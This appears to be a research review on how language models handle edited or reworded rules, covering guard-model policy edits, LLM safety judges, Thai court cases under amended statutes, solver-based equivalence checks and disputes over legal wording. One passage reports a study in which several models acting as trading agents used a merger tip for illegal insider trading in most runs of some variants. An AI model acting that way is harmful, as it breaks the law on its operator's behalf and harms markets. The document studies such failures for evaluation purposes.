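| 14 days | 90 days | Allowed | Compliant | Unsafe |
| 14 days | 30 days | Allowed | Compliant | Unsafe |

The compliance output was "compliant" in every case. That was the correct answer for all the retention controls, so the output would have scored perfectly on them even without using the policy. Without the affected cases, the result would have looked like perfect stability.

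The safety output changed exactly when it should have, so without the controls it would have appeared to handle every edit. But it also rejected a 14-day period under a 90-day maximum. A crude check for whether the two numbers match would give the same four answers, because the only matching pair is 90 and 90. Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and there may be others. Testing a 60-day period would help, because the original policy allows it but a check for matching numbers would reject it.

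The two outputs use the same internal vector, so an edit may have affected the model internally even if one verdict stays the same. Deng's probes suggested that Llama 3 similarly represented differences in meaning that its stated answers often missed. To find out whether a guard follows an edited policy, a developer has to test the output that controls the agent.

The experiment is small, the model has only about 2 billion parameters, and the cases within each subject are similar. When the researchers accounted for this similarity, the 95% interval around the compliance output's 70% success rate ran from 30% to 100%. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often guard models follow edits in general.

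### Verdicts that change with the wording

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests the second half of the standard, which concerns harmless edits, by rewording the policy that an LLM judge uses to assess a record of an agent's actions. In one case, the agent had looked up public information and paraphrased it for educational purposes. A DeepSeek model classified this as safe in all three runs under the original policy, and again under a version rewritten in the passive voice.

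The same model called the same actions unsafe when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, including "is prohibited from" for "must not", and when they moved an exception for authorized actions to the front. Both times, its explanation brought in copyright and described the actions as unauthorized disclosure. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because the model gave identical verdicts across the three runs of the original wording. The researchers suggest that certain phrases lead the model to treat a case as a particular type of violation, but this one case is not enough to establish that.

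The case was published as an example of failure, so it shows that rewording a rule without changing its meaning can reverse a model's verdict, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It is consistent with Ozeki and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o did not reliably infer "must not" from "not permitted to".

Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* measures how rewording affects compliance with a law that stays the same. The model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. Using the tip would be illegal insider trading. The researchers wrote 36 versions of the scenario that varied the names, wording, punctuation and formatting, and ran each one 300 times on seven models.

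GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade every time. The other four models, from Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba, were very inconsistent. Three of them had no violations under some formulations and violation rates between 70% and 88% under others. Llama 3.3 broke the law in 88.3% of runs when the company was called Phoenix Asset Management and 43.0% when it was called Meridian Partners. With 300 runs each, chance would normally move either figure by no more than about six points, so the name evidently affected the result.

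These edits changed the description of the situation but not the legal rule. A few full rewrites also changed minor facts, such as whether the stock had lost 7% or 8%. The experiment therefore shows how easily irrelevant details can affect compliance, but it does not directly test a reworded rule. The three models that always refused may have applied the law consistently or refused anything resembling insider trading. A version in which the company had already announced the merger would help separate these explanations, since a model that applied the law should then be willing to trade.

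The four inconsistent models also broke the law more often in the original published scenario than they did on average in the reworded versions. Aithos suggests that the models may have learned to imitate the behaviour described in the published paper, or that the rewording may have removed subtle cues that encouraged lawbreaking. If imitation is the cause, this would be another example of familiar text affecting a verdict.

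People who need legal help rarely describe their problems as lawyers would. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* takes tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and rewrites the facts in calm everyday language and then in the language of someone in distress, without changing the legal question or the scoring. Of three frontier models, some were almost unaffected, while others got significantly worse as the language moved further from the expert version. The distressed version occasionally helped, because the added emphasis made an important fact clearer.

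A larger study suggests that synonyms hurt models' performance more than changes in sentence structure do. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three sets of questions, none of them about applying rules. They had Llama 3.3 replace words with synonyms in one version and change only the sentence structure in another, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, average accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points with synonyms and 1.64 with new sentence structures. Synonyms also hurt performance more on the other two sets, which test reading comprehension and medical advice, but by smaller margins.

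Some of the synonyms probably changed the meaning. In one published example, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The edit changes the correct answer from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of the theory, so a student who knew the theory well could still hesitate. Replacing a defined term like "outage" with an everyday synonym causes the same problem. The 7.72-point fall therefore includes both failures to recognise the same meaning and reasonable reactions to a changed term.

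Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, and conclude that size does not guarantee robustness. However, a model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options scores about 25%, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% before the edits and lost only 0.9 points. In the Qwen3 family, the model with 235 billion parameters lost 9.4 of the 60.5 points it had scored above chance (about 16%), while the model with 4 billion lost 9.7 of 41.0 (about 24%), so the larger model was more robust on this measure. On the reading and medical questions, larger models tended to lose less even without this adjustment.

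Changing how numbers are written in a prompt can also affect a model's answers. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) rewrote school maths problems with edits such as "$5" to "5 dollars". These edits turned correct answers into wrong ones on 40% to 63% of the problems, depending on the model. The three models were small and are now old, and these figures leave out problems that went from wrong to right. Still, a tester should not assume that a model will treat "72" and "seventy-two" alike, as a reader would.

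### Thai court cases under two versions of the law

The best evidence on both halves of the standard comes from *NitiBench+*, which uses real statutes and 1,670 decided cases from three Thai courts. In its main experiment, 13 open models received the facts of each case, the date of the decision and the sections of law the court had relied on. Each model answered once with the text in force on that date and once with the text current in September 2026. The newer text is wrong for an old case, because the court had to apply the law in force at the time.

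In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, surviving parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings as eligible recipients. A 2015 amendment added them. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly applies whichever version of the statute it is given, rejecting the sister's claim under the old text and accepting it under the current one.

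A lower score with the current text can be a good sign. If an amendment changed the rule that decides a case, a model that follows the supplied text should move away from the court's answer, while a model that ignores the text would keep the same score. If the amendment changed only the wording, the score should not change.

Three LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 with the rubric that the Thai Bar Council uses for its exams, which covers both the verdict and the reasoning. The experiment included 759 cases whose relevant sections had changed but still existed. The researchers separated them by whether the amendment changed the rule on which the question turned:

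| Type of amendment | Cases | Average loss with the current text | Loss for smaller edits | Loss for larger edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changed | 428 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Wording only | 331 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

On average, the models' answers changed when the rule changed but not when only its wording did. The 95% interval for the average loss was 0.38 to 0.53 for rule changes and −0.03 to 0.03 for wording changes. In a control group of cases with unchanged statutes, the average difference was 0.01.

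Wording-only changes did not lower scores, which also suggests that the judges did not often mark answers down simply for using newer terms. This was a possible problem because the judges compared each answer with the court's own reasoning, which relied on the old text.

The size of an edit had no clear effect when only the wording changed. *NitiBench+* measures size as the share of three-character sequences that the two texts do not have in common, and divides smaller from larger edits at 0.24. When the rule changed, both smaller and larger edits led to losses, but the losses from larger edits were more than twice as great. Across all 759 cases, size and loss had a rank correlation of 0.35, so size gives some indication of the loss but does not show whether the rule changed. Most wording-only edits were small, with a median size of 0.10, so the result for thorough rewording rests on fewer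 cases.

A 1999 amendment to the Thai bankruptcy act shows how a small edit can change a rule. Section 116 originally said that "the two preceding sections" did not affect the rights of buyers who had acquired property in good faith and for value before the bankruptcy petition. The amendment replaced that phrase with "Section 115", so the exception no longer applied to section 114. In a 1996 case, a court had revoked a sale under section 114, so the buyer's position depended on which version applied.

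The paper's example of a wording-only change is a rule on divorce. The 1976 text divides marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and the 2025 text divides it equally between the spouses. The question in the case was whether a couple should split two plots of land in half, and the answer is the same under both texts.

However, this edit does not preserve meaning in general. Thailand opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2025, and the new text covers a divorce between two women, while the old text, read literally, does not. The label is still right for the experiment, which tests only whether the amendment changed the rule that decides the particular case. The 331 "wording only" cases may therefore include other amendments that matter to different people. The zero shows that the models' scores held steady where an amendment made no difference to the question, and such amendments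 include more than harmless paraphrases.

The paper is also unclear about who labelled the amendments. According to the text, the researchers did so manually, but according to the note to the results, "the judge" did. If an LLM judge assigned the labels and similar models then graded the answers, the labels and grades could contain the same mistakes. Human labels would be a more independent check.

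The averages don't show how often individual answers were wrong. A harmless edit could raise one answer by two points and lower another by two, and the average change would still be zero. Whoever asked for the second answer would get worse advice because of the wording. The safety-judge example shows that such reversals can happen.

The loss of 0.45 also doesn't measure how often the models failed to follow a changed rule. Some amendments alter part of the reasoning but leave the verdict the same, so nobody knows how many points a model that followed every text perfectly would have lost. Across all 759 amended cases, the models agreed with the court 57.6% of the time with the current text and 59.2% with the text in force. Most of the difference in scores came from the quality of the reasoning. Even among answers that agreed with the court, the average grade rose from 4.83 with the current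 text to 5.12 with the text in force.

*NitiBench+* also did not show the models the old and new texts side by side or ask them whether the law had changed. It therefore does not measure how often models miss changes or raise false alarms when comparing drafts.

It also provides little evidence about how strongly a memorised version influences a model, because most of the 13 models had memorised almost no Thai law. Without the statutes in the prompt, the best of them reached an F1 of only 0.30 for citing the sections the court had relied on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has memorised far more. On a subset of 500 of the 1,670 cases, it scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory, compared with 5.83 for the best of the 13 models with the correct law supplied. Its score rose to 8.04 when it received the correct sections, so it evidently made some use of them. But the researchers did not give it both versions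 of the amended statutes, and a model that has memorised one version well is the most likely to keep applying it when the prompt contains the other.

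## Checking an edit by looking for a case where the versions differ

A test of an edited rule needs cases that the edit affects, such as the outage with 450 customers. One such case proves that the edit changed the rule's meaning, because an edit that preserves meaning changes no verdicts.

However, failing to find a case where the versions differ proves that they mean the same thing only if the search covered every possible case. Suppose a tester invents unreported outages at random, each with between 1 and 10,000 customers offline, and compares the verdicts under "more than 500" and "500 or more". After a hundred outages, the chance of having hit exactly 500 is only about 1%, so the tester will almost certainly find no difference and may conclude that the edit preserved the rule's meaning.

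### Searching every case at once

A program called an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") can do better. It tries either to find values that make a formula true or to prove that none exist. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that one part of the solver handles the "and", "or" and "not", and another handles subject matter such as arithmetic. The solver can therefore rule out infinitely many numbers in a single step instead of trying them one by one.

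Checking an edit this way takes three steps:

1. Translate both versions of the rule into logic, using the same variables for the same facts.
2. Ask the solver for values that produce a breach under one version but not the other.
3. Turn those values back into an ordinary description of a case, and check it against the two original texts.

For the outage clause, let *n* be the number of customers affected, and let *r* mean that the operator reported the outage within 72 hours. The old version is breached when *n* > 500 and *r* is false, and the new one when *n* ≥ 500 and *r* is false. The solver looks for values that make exactly one of these true:

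(*n* > 500 and not *r*) ≠ (*n* ≥ 500 and not *r*)

If *r* is true, there is no breach under either version, so the versions differ only when *r* is false and *n* is 500. In English, this is an outage that affected exactly 500 customers and that the operator did not report in time. If no values had made the versions differ, the solver would have proved that the two formulas are logically equivalent.

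A solver may also run out of time or give up before reaching either result, because no method can settle every formula containing "for all" and "there is". *FOL-Proof* (2026), a system that checks translations of sentences into logic, abstains when it cannot resolve a comparison. *ITPEval* (2026) checked mathematical statements that models had translated between proof-checking languages. It established that 174 of 322 translations matched a reference version, but it describes the rest as "not established equivalent" because its search can miss proofs that exist. Reporting "no difference found" after a timeout would treat a failed search as proof that the versions are equivalent.

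The method is older than language models. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) cites a 2005 paper on "change-impact analysis" for the rules that decide who may open which computer files and services. Those rules are already written in a formal language, so nobody has to translate them into one.

### Hours, days and half a customer

With rules in ordinary language, the result depends on decisions that someone makes during translation:

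| Edit | Decision made in translation | What the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| "more than 500" to "500 or more" | Customers come in whole numbers | Exactly 500 customers |
| "more than 500" to "at least 501" | Customers come in whole numbers | No difference |
| "more than 500" to "at least 501" | The number can be a fraction | For example, 500.5 customers |
| "72 hours" to "three days" | A day is any 24 consecutive hours | No difference |
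| "72 hours" to "three days" | Days and hours run as in US federal courts | For example, an outage at 10:20 on Wednesday and a report at noon on Monday |
| "72 hours" to "three days" | The two deadlines are unrelated yes-or-no facts | A report that meets one deadline and misses the other, with no times attached |

The fractional customer is a false alarm, but anyone who reads the case will spot it. Translation errors that hide a real difference are harder to catch, because the solver returns "no difference" and there is no case to read. If the translator assumed that a day means 24 hours, for example, the solver's proof is correct for the two formulas, but nothing in its output shows the assumption.

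Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that translates company policies into logic, and its guidance shows how such assumptions can enter the translation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the descriptions of variables the most important factor in translation accuracy. It advises customers to state units and gives the example "2 years = 24 months". A description that included "3 days = 72 hours" would decide the question about the deadline before the solver ran.

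A translator who uses one variable for both "outage" and "service interruption" has likewise decided that they mean the same thing. The translator must also decide whether "may cancel by phone or by email" allows each method separately, a reading called free-choice permission. If the formula allows each separately, splitting the clause into two permissions doesn't change any verdict.

### How well models translate rules into logic

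The best evidence on legal rules comes from *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), which used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. No correct translations of these rules existed. A model translated each rule into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. Each step was a separate call, so the model had no access to its earlier output. The solver Z3 then compared the two formulas.

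If they differed, a model found the first wrong step, redid it and regenerated everything after it, for up to three rounds.

| Rules | Model | Formulas equivalent at first | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

When Claude looked for the faulty step in GPT-5.2's work, the repaired figures for GPT-5.2 rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

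These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without knowing which had passed the solver's check. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were also faithful and 3 had minor errors. So in most of the failures, the first translation was faithful and the error came later.

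The English translated back from the formula was meant only to reword the rule, yet between a third and just over half of the rules failed the first comparison. Some of the rewordings had changed the meaning, but many of the failures were probably false alarms. This is a problem for comparing drafts, because a tool that translated the old and new versions of a rule separately could raise similar false alarms.

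The repair step would be an unsafe remedy because it stops once the two formulas match. That makes sense for two translations of one rule, but if the step were applied to the old and new versions of an amended rule, it could remove the difference the tool is meant to find. A developer could instead repair the translation of each version separately and then compare them.

The check can miss a change when both translations contain the same error. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that if the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. They gave the models a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 terms for describing traffic or wildlife, which keeps the variables consistent but cannot cover everything. If a vocabulary for telecoms had a term for "outage" but none for "major outage", an amendment that added "major" to a clause might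 leave its formula unchanged.

For 26 of the rules, there was at least one model with which no repair method worked. The problems included missing vocabulary, combinations of "and" and "or", exceptions that came back with their meaning reversed, and thresholds that depended on another fact. Drafters often amend exactly these parts of a rule. The researchers also translated each rule alone, without the definitions and exceptions in other sections.

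Other studies use a solver to check whether a model's formula is equivalent to a reference translation. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, trained a small Qwen model on a larger model's translations. On sentences written for tests of logical reasoning, its first attempt was right 44.1% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts was right 55.2% of the time. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, translated technical requirements from aerospace, robotics and other fields into temporal logic. Their system's formulas were free of contradictions in 86% of cases but equivalent to the reference in only 28%.

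### Studies that use a model as the judge

A solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same names for the same things. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) worked with requirements such as "The drone can guarantee that it will return to base sooner or later". If the reference formula uses "at_base" for the goal and a model's formula uses "returned_to_base", a solver treats them as two unrelated facts. Checking equivalence in this logic also takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore accepted exact matches automatically and sent the rest to an LLM judge.

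That choice greatly affected the results. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 matched the reference exactly on 21% of the test requirements, but its score with the judge was 69%. With examples, that score rose to 86%, the highest in the study.

The score also depended on which model did the judging. Aruta and colleagues tried six judges and had two experts label 599 translations, giving extra weight to those the judges disagreed on. GPT-5.4 was the best translator, but it agreed poorly with the experts (a kappa of 0.24), and GPT-5.2 agreed even less (0.16). The older open model Llama 3.3 70B agreed with them most (0.59). The two GPT models were the strictest judges and often rejected translations that only renamed something. When both rejected a translation that Llama had accepted, the experts who reviewed such cases agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times.

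Using a model as the judge is also circular. Researchers turn to logic because they don't fully trust a model's opinion on whether two texts mean the same thing, and then ask a model whether two formulas mean the same thing. The problem is worst when the same model translates and judges, since a misreading that produced a wrong formula can also make that formula look right.

Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro both to translate requirements for robots into formal queries and to judge the translations. Of the 72 queries, 25 matched the reference exactly. As judge, the model accepted 31 more, which raised the accuracy from 34.7% to 77.8%. In one of the three scenarios, it accepted all 25 of the queries that differed from the reference, compared with 6 of 19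 in the other two. The higher acceptance rate may be justified, because that scenario allowed several ways to check whether a robot had finished a task, but without a human check, nobody can tell how many of those 25 accepted queries were correct.

### A commercial system that compares translations

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025) announced the general release of a service that companies use to check a chatbot's answers against their policies. The service translates a policy into logic once, and experts at the company can then correct the translation. It translates each answer three times, using several language models, and a solver compares the results. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the user sees two competing translations and a distinguishing case, which is a set of facts that fits one translation but not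 the other.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, tested the service on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, three times each. They had made some answers wrong by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. An LLM judge assessed the same answers for comparison:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) |
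|---|---|---|
| One translation, then the solver | 317 | 27 |
| Three translations that must all agree, then the solver | 169 | 10 |
| One LLM judge | 400 | 35 |
| Three LLM judgments that must all agree | 366 | 30 |

Comparing translations removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong approvals, but also almost half of the correct ones. A wrong approval is like a missed change, and wrongly withholding approval is like a false alarm, so the service misses very little at the expense of many false alarms. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The similar figure in the paper, 99.4%, is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, and the service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

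The test used policies that no expert had corrected. On an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0 out of 18, although the people making the corrections had access to most of those tests. One problem they found was that the first translation denied refunds to all passengers who missed a flight, even though another part of the document made an exception for passengers whom the airline had refused to board.

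### Asking a model only about the difference

The most common translation of a rule can still be wrong. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, had Claude Opus 4.6 translate 64 rules for configuring AWS services ten times each. For 44 of the rules, all ten translations were equivalent. For the other 20, the researchers deployed test configurations on AWS to find out what each rule allowed. In 5 of those 20 cases, the most common translation permitted something that the rule forbade.

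One rule required logging for all methods (types of request) in a service. Four of the ten translations accepted a configuration with no methods, since it contained no method without logging. Three others required at least one method. AWS treats a configuration with no methods as a violation, so the four translations that accepted it, the largest group, were wrong.

Acar and Goldweber's alternative starts with the strictest translations and considers looser ones step by step. At each step, the solver works out exactly which cases the looser translation would add, and the model answers only whether the rule allows those cases. Across the 20 rules, this method never chose a translation that was too permissive. When the researchers instead asked the same model about each whole translation, it approved an overly permissive translation for 5 of the rules and rejected every translation for 6.

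The same idea would suit edits such as the one to the threshold, where the model would have to judge only one case, an outage affecting exactly 500 customers. However, the method depends on the model's answers. In a larger set of 152 statements, the method chose at least three translations that were too permissive. Claude also filled every language-model role, so a misreading of a rule could affect both the translations and the answers about them.

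### Cheaper checks

The simplest alternative is to ask a model to write test cases and decide each one under both versions. This needs no formal logic, but it usually can't cover every case, so it tends to miss changes. It is much more likely to catch them if the prompt asks for cases that target the edited words. Outages with 499, 500 and 501 customers would expose the change in the threshold, while a hundred random ones probably would not. The method can also raise a false alarm if the model decides a case wrongly under one version.

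Some researchers use tests only when proof is unavailable. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) had models write programs that check whether text meets a requirement. The researchers could prove that programs in a solver's language were equivalent to a correct version, but they relied on samples for Python programs because they knew of no method for proving two Python functions equivalent.

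A solver can also generate the tests. The AWS service does this for translated policies and gives each test the verdict that follows from the formulas. If someone who knows the policy disagrees with a verdict, the translation is wrong. This check could expose an assumption about the length of a day that comparing two formulas would miss.

Panels of models help less than one might expect from their size, because the members make similar mistakes. When GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a renamed translation, the other often did too. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three LLM judgments to agree removed only 5 of a single judge's 35 wrong approvals. Requiring a unanimous vote to call two versions equivalent will raise more false alarms than requiring a majority, but neither rule can catch a change that every member overlooks.

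Two-way entailment is a common filter for paraphrases, but it tends to raise false alarms. Amrollahi and colleagues ran an older entailment model on each Texas rule and the English version translated back from its formula. The model labelled the two texts equivalent in 42% of the results where the solver had found the formulas equivalent, and in 38% of those where it had not. It often labelled the reworded rule as stricter, apparently because the rewording used long variable names from the formula.

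LLM judges seem to do much better as filters, at least on easier material. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used them to select rewordings of test questions that kept the meaning. On 1,072 pairs, people agreed with the filter between 96.9% and 98.0% of the time, depending on the set of questions. But the pairs were questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", and a model had written the rewordings to preserve the meaning. A filter can do well on such pairs even if it can't detect a minimal edit to a threshold.

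## Edits on which competent readers disagree

Scoring a model on edits requires knowing the right answers. The change from "more than 500 customers" to "500 or more" is easy to label, but judges disagree about other edits even after considering the same case. The dispute can be over the meaning of the new wording or of the original.

### When new words count as new law

US courts start by presuming that a legislature amends a statute for a reason. In Stone v. INS (1995), the Supreme Court presumed that an amendment is meant to have "real and substantial effect". This is a sensible starting point because most of the altered provisions in Yu and colleagues' EU data changed in meaning. Other evidence can override the presumption, such as evidence that legislators only wanted to clarify what the law already required.

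The presumption that a change in wording changes a law's meaning doesn't apply when a legislature reorganises its laws without intending to change them (a recodification) or when drafters rewrite them in plainer language (a restyling). *Reading Law* (2012), Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's guide to interpreting legal texts, explicitly excepts both. Courts then assume the meaning has stayed the same unless there is clear evidence of a change.

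Whether an edit changed a law's meaning can determine where a corporation can be sued for patent infringement. Before 1948, a patent owner could sue in the district of which the defendant was "an inhabitant". When Congress recodified the law that year, it changed the phrase to where the defendant "resides". Another section of the new code defined a corporation's residence to include places where it merely did business. In Fourco Glass v. Transmirra (1957), the Supreme Court nevertheless held that the edit had not changed the law's meaning, so for patent suits a corporation still resided only in the state where it was incorporated.

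Congress rewrote the general definition of corporate residence in 1988 but did not change the section on where patent suits can be filed. Two years later, the appeals court that specialises in patents decided that the new definition applied to patent suits. Patent owners could then sue a company in almost any district where it sold the disputed product. This lasted until TC Heartland v. Kraft (2017), when the Supreme Court held that "resides" in the patent section had kept its 1957 meaning. Annotators making a benchmark in 2010 would have labelled the 1988 edit as changing where patent owners could sue, while annotators in 2018 would have labelled it as leaving that unchanged. They could not have determined the right label by comparing the wording or checking a dictionary.

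### From "shall" to "should" and back

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, went through a general restyling in 2007. The drafting committee's notes describe the changes as "intended to be stylistic only", but one of them, to Rule 56, was reversed three years later.

Rule 56 lets a judge decide a case without a trial, by summary judgment, when the parties have no genuine dispute about any important fact. The old rule said that judgment "shall be rendered" in that situation. The restyling committee avoided "shall" throughout the rules because readers give the word several meanings, and in Rule 56 the committee replaced it with "should".

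Changing "shall" to "should" preserved the summary judgment rule if "shall" had already let judges deny summary judgment and hold a trial without a factual dispute. The committee's 2007 note relied on case law going back to 1948 that allowed this. But in Celotex v. Catrett (1986), the Supreme Court said that the plain language of the rule "mandates" summary judgment. On that reading, the edit turned a duty into a recommendation. The two readings of "shall" conflict when a judge finds no factual dispute but sends the case to trial anyway.

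The committee restored "shall" in 2010. It explained in a new note that neither "must" nor "should" suited the case law, and that removing "shall" had created an unacceptable risk of changing the standard. Because readers disagreed about what "shall" had meant, any clearer word would have favored one reading, and only keeping "shall" was certain to preserve the rule.

### A missing comma and the word "and"

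Punctuation can also make competent readers disagree about what a rule means. Maine's overtime law used to exempt people who did certain work with perishable food, such as canning or storing it. The list of exempt activities ended with "packing for shipment or distribution", with no comma before "or". In O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy (2017), delivery drivers who distributed food but did not pack it argued that this last item covered only packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. The dairy argued that distribution was a separate activity, so the drivers were exempt.

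Both sides had good arguments. A comma after "shipment" would have supported the dairy, so its absence helped the drivers. The grammar also helped them, since every other activity in the list ended in "-ing" and "distribution" did not. However, legislators following Maine's drafting manual would have left out the comma before the last item in a list. The dairy also pointed out that on the drivers' reading, the list had no "or" before its final item.

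The trial judge agreed with the dairy. The appeals court found the exemption ambiguous and ruled for the drivers, because Maine courts interpret the overtime law generously towards workers. The dairy later settled for $5 million.

If a copy editor had added the comma before the lawsuit, the trial judge would presumably have considered it a harmless correction, but the drivers would have thought it took away their overtime pay. The legislature later separated the activities with semicolons and changed "distribution" to "distributing", which settled the question for future cases.

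In Pulsifer v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court had to interpret "and" in a law that lets some drug offenders avoid a mandatory minimum sentence. One condition is that the defendant "does not have" three things, which can be abbreviated as:

- A: more than four criminal history points, leaving out those from minor offences
- B: a prior three-point offence
- C: a prior two-point violent offence

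The word "and" connects B and C. Mark Pulsifer had A and B but not C. Six justices held that a defendant must lack each of the three, so Pulsifer did not qualify. Three dissented, arguing that the law excluded only defendants who had all three. In logical notation:

Majority: (not A) and (not B) and (not C)

Dissent: not (A and B and C)

The majority accepted that the grammar allowed either reading and relied partly on arithmetic. Someone with both a three-point and a two-point offence would normally have five points, so the dissent's reading would make the condition of having more than four points redundant.

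If Congress changed "and" to "or", the law would require that the defendant not have A, B or C. That matches the majority's reading, so the edit would preserve the meaning as the Court now understands it. On the dissenters' reading, it would change the meaning and make Pulsifer and many others ineligible. A solver could not settle which side is right, because the justices disagreed about which formula translates the original text.

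### Information missing from the two versions

In all four disputes, readers used information from outside the texts: a recodification's purpose, a committee's notes, earlier decisions, a drafting manual, or a policy of protecting workers. The same edit can even have different correct labels. A court would be inclined to read a change from "inhabitant" to "resides" as substantive in an ordinary amendment and as editorial in a recodification. A model given only the two sentences cannot determine whether the change came from an ordinary amendment or a recodification.

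Supplying the background helps, but competent readers also disagree about when to use it. Scher (2025) explains in *Beyond Words* that textualist judges follow the ordinary meaning of a law's words and consult its legislative history only if the text is ambiguous. There is no fixed test for how unclear a text must be, and judges set the threshold at different levels.

A useful tool would at least recognise when a text is open to dispute. Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight federal appeals cases was ambiguous and measured the probabilities it assigned to its answers. The model disagreed with the court in four cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of disagreement is about 16% to 84%, so the result is only weak evidence of how well even this model, now superseded, detects ambiguity.

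### The case for asking a model

Some lawyers want to use language models for the interpretation itself. In their 2024 article *Generative Interpretation*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that models can estimate the ordinary meaning of a contract's words in context and measure how ambiguous those words are. Dictionaries, expert witnesses and surveys can be expensive, and judges can choose whichever dictionary suits them. An imperfect model can therefore still be useful if it is cheaper and harder to manipulate than the alternatives.

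Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit tried the idea in a case about whether a landscaper's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Dictionaries didn't settle what "landscaping" meant, so he asked ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answer was that installing the trampoline could count. The court decided the case on other grounds. In a second case, about a robber who had held a cashier at gunpoint, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" means. Their definitions emphasised physical force or barriers. The court, with Newsom's agreement, still held that the robber had restrained the cashier, so even a judge who consults models may find that ordinary meaning doesn't decide the case.

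### Answers that depend on the question

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein retested Arbel and Hoffman's examples in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). One was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Adding "first" before "files" in such an agreement would only clarify it if the first filing already counted, but would change its meaning if the second did.

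Arbel and Hoffman had used OpenAI's davinci-003, which gave "second" a probability of almost 95%, more than 100 times that of "first". OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time of the retest. Its recommended replacement, a version of GPT-3.5, gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second" under the same conditions. The replacement's result also depended on how its own sentence began. "First" was twice as likely as "second" when the model was completing "the ... filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" when it was completing "the date of the ... filing".

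Grimmelmann and colleagues then turned the question into multiple choice and swapped the options:

| Model | Probability of A when A is "first" | Probability of A when A is "second" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 91% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9% | 100% |

The first two models agreed only in choosing option A, so agreement between models may be poor evidence of what a text means. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, chose "second" in either order. GPT-4 Turbo was less affected by the order, but swapping the spouses' names raised the probability that it immediately answered "second" from 18% to 49%. Most of that difference was in how often it hedged, so it doesn't show that the names reversed its answer.

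All these models are now obsolete. The more lasting objection is that using the same model and prompt every time would make the answers repeatable but wouldn't show that they measure how people use words. Grimmelmann and colleagues call the lack of repeatability the reliability gap, and the lack of evidence that the answers measure usage the epistemic gap.

Even a neutral-looking addition can reverse an answer. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) started with Newsom's trampoline question. The answer from Ministral 8B, a small open model, was that the installation could count as landscaping. When the question continued "If not, what would you call it?", the answer was that it typically would not. Because the researchers were looking for prompts that would reverse the answer and report one response to each, they present this as a demonstration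 of the risk and make no claim about how common it is. They also describe an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert put Newsom's question to ChatGPT 100 times and got a plain yes 68 times and a qualified answer the other 32.

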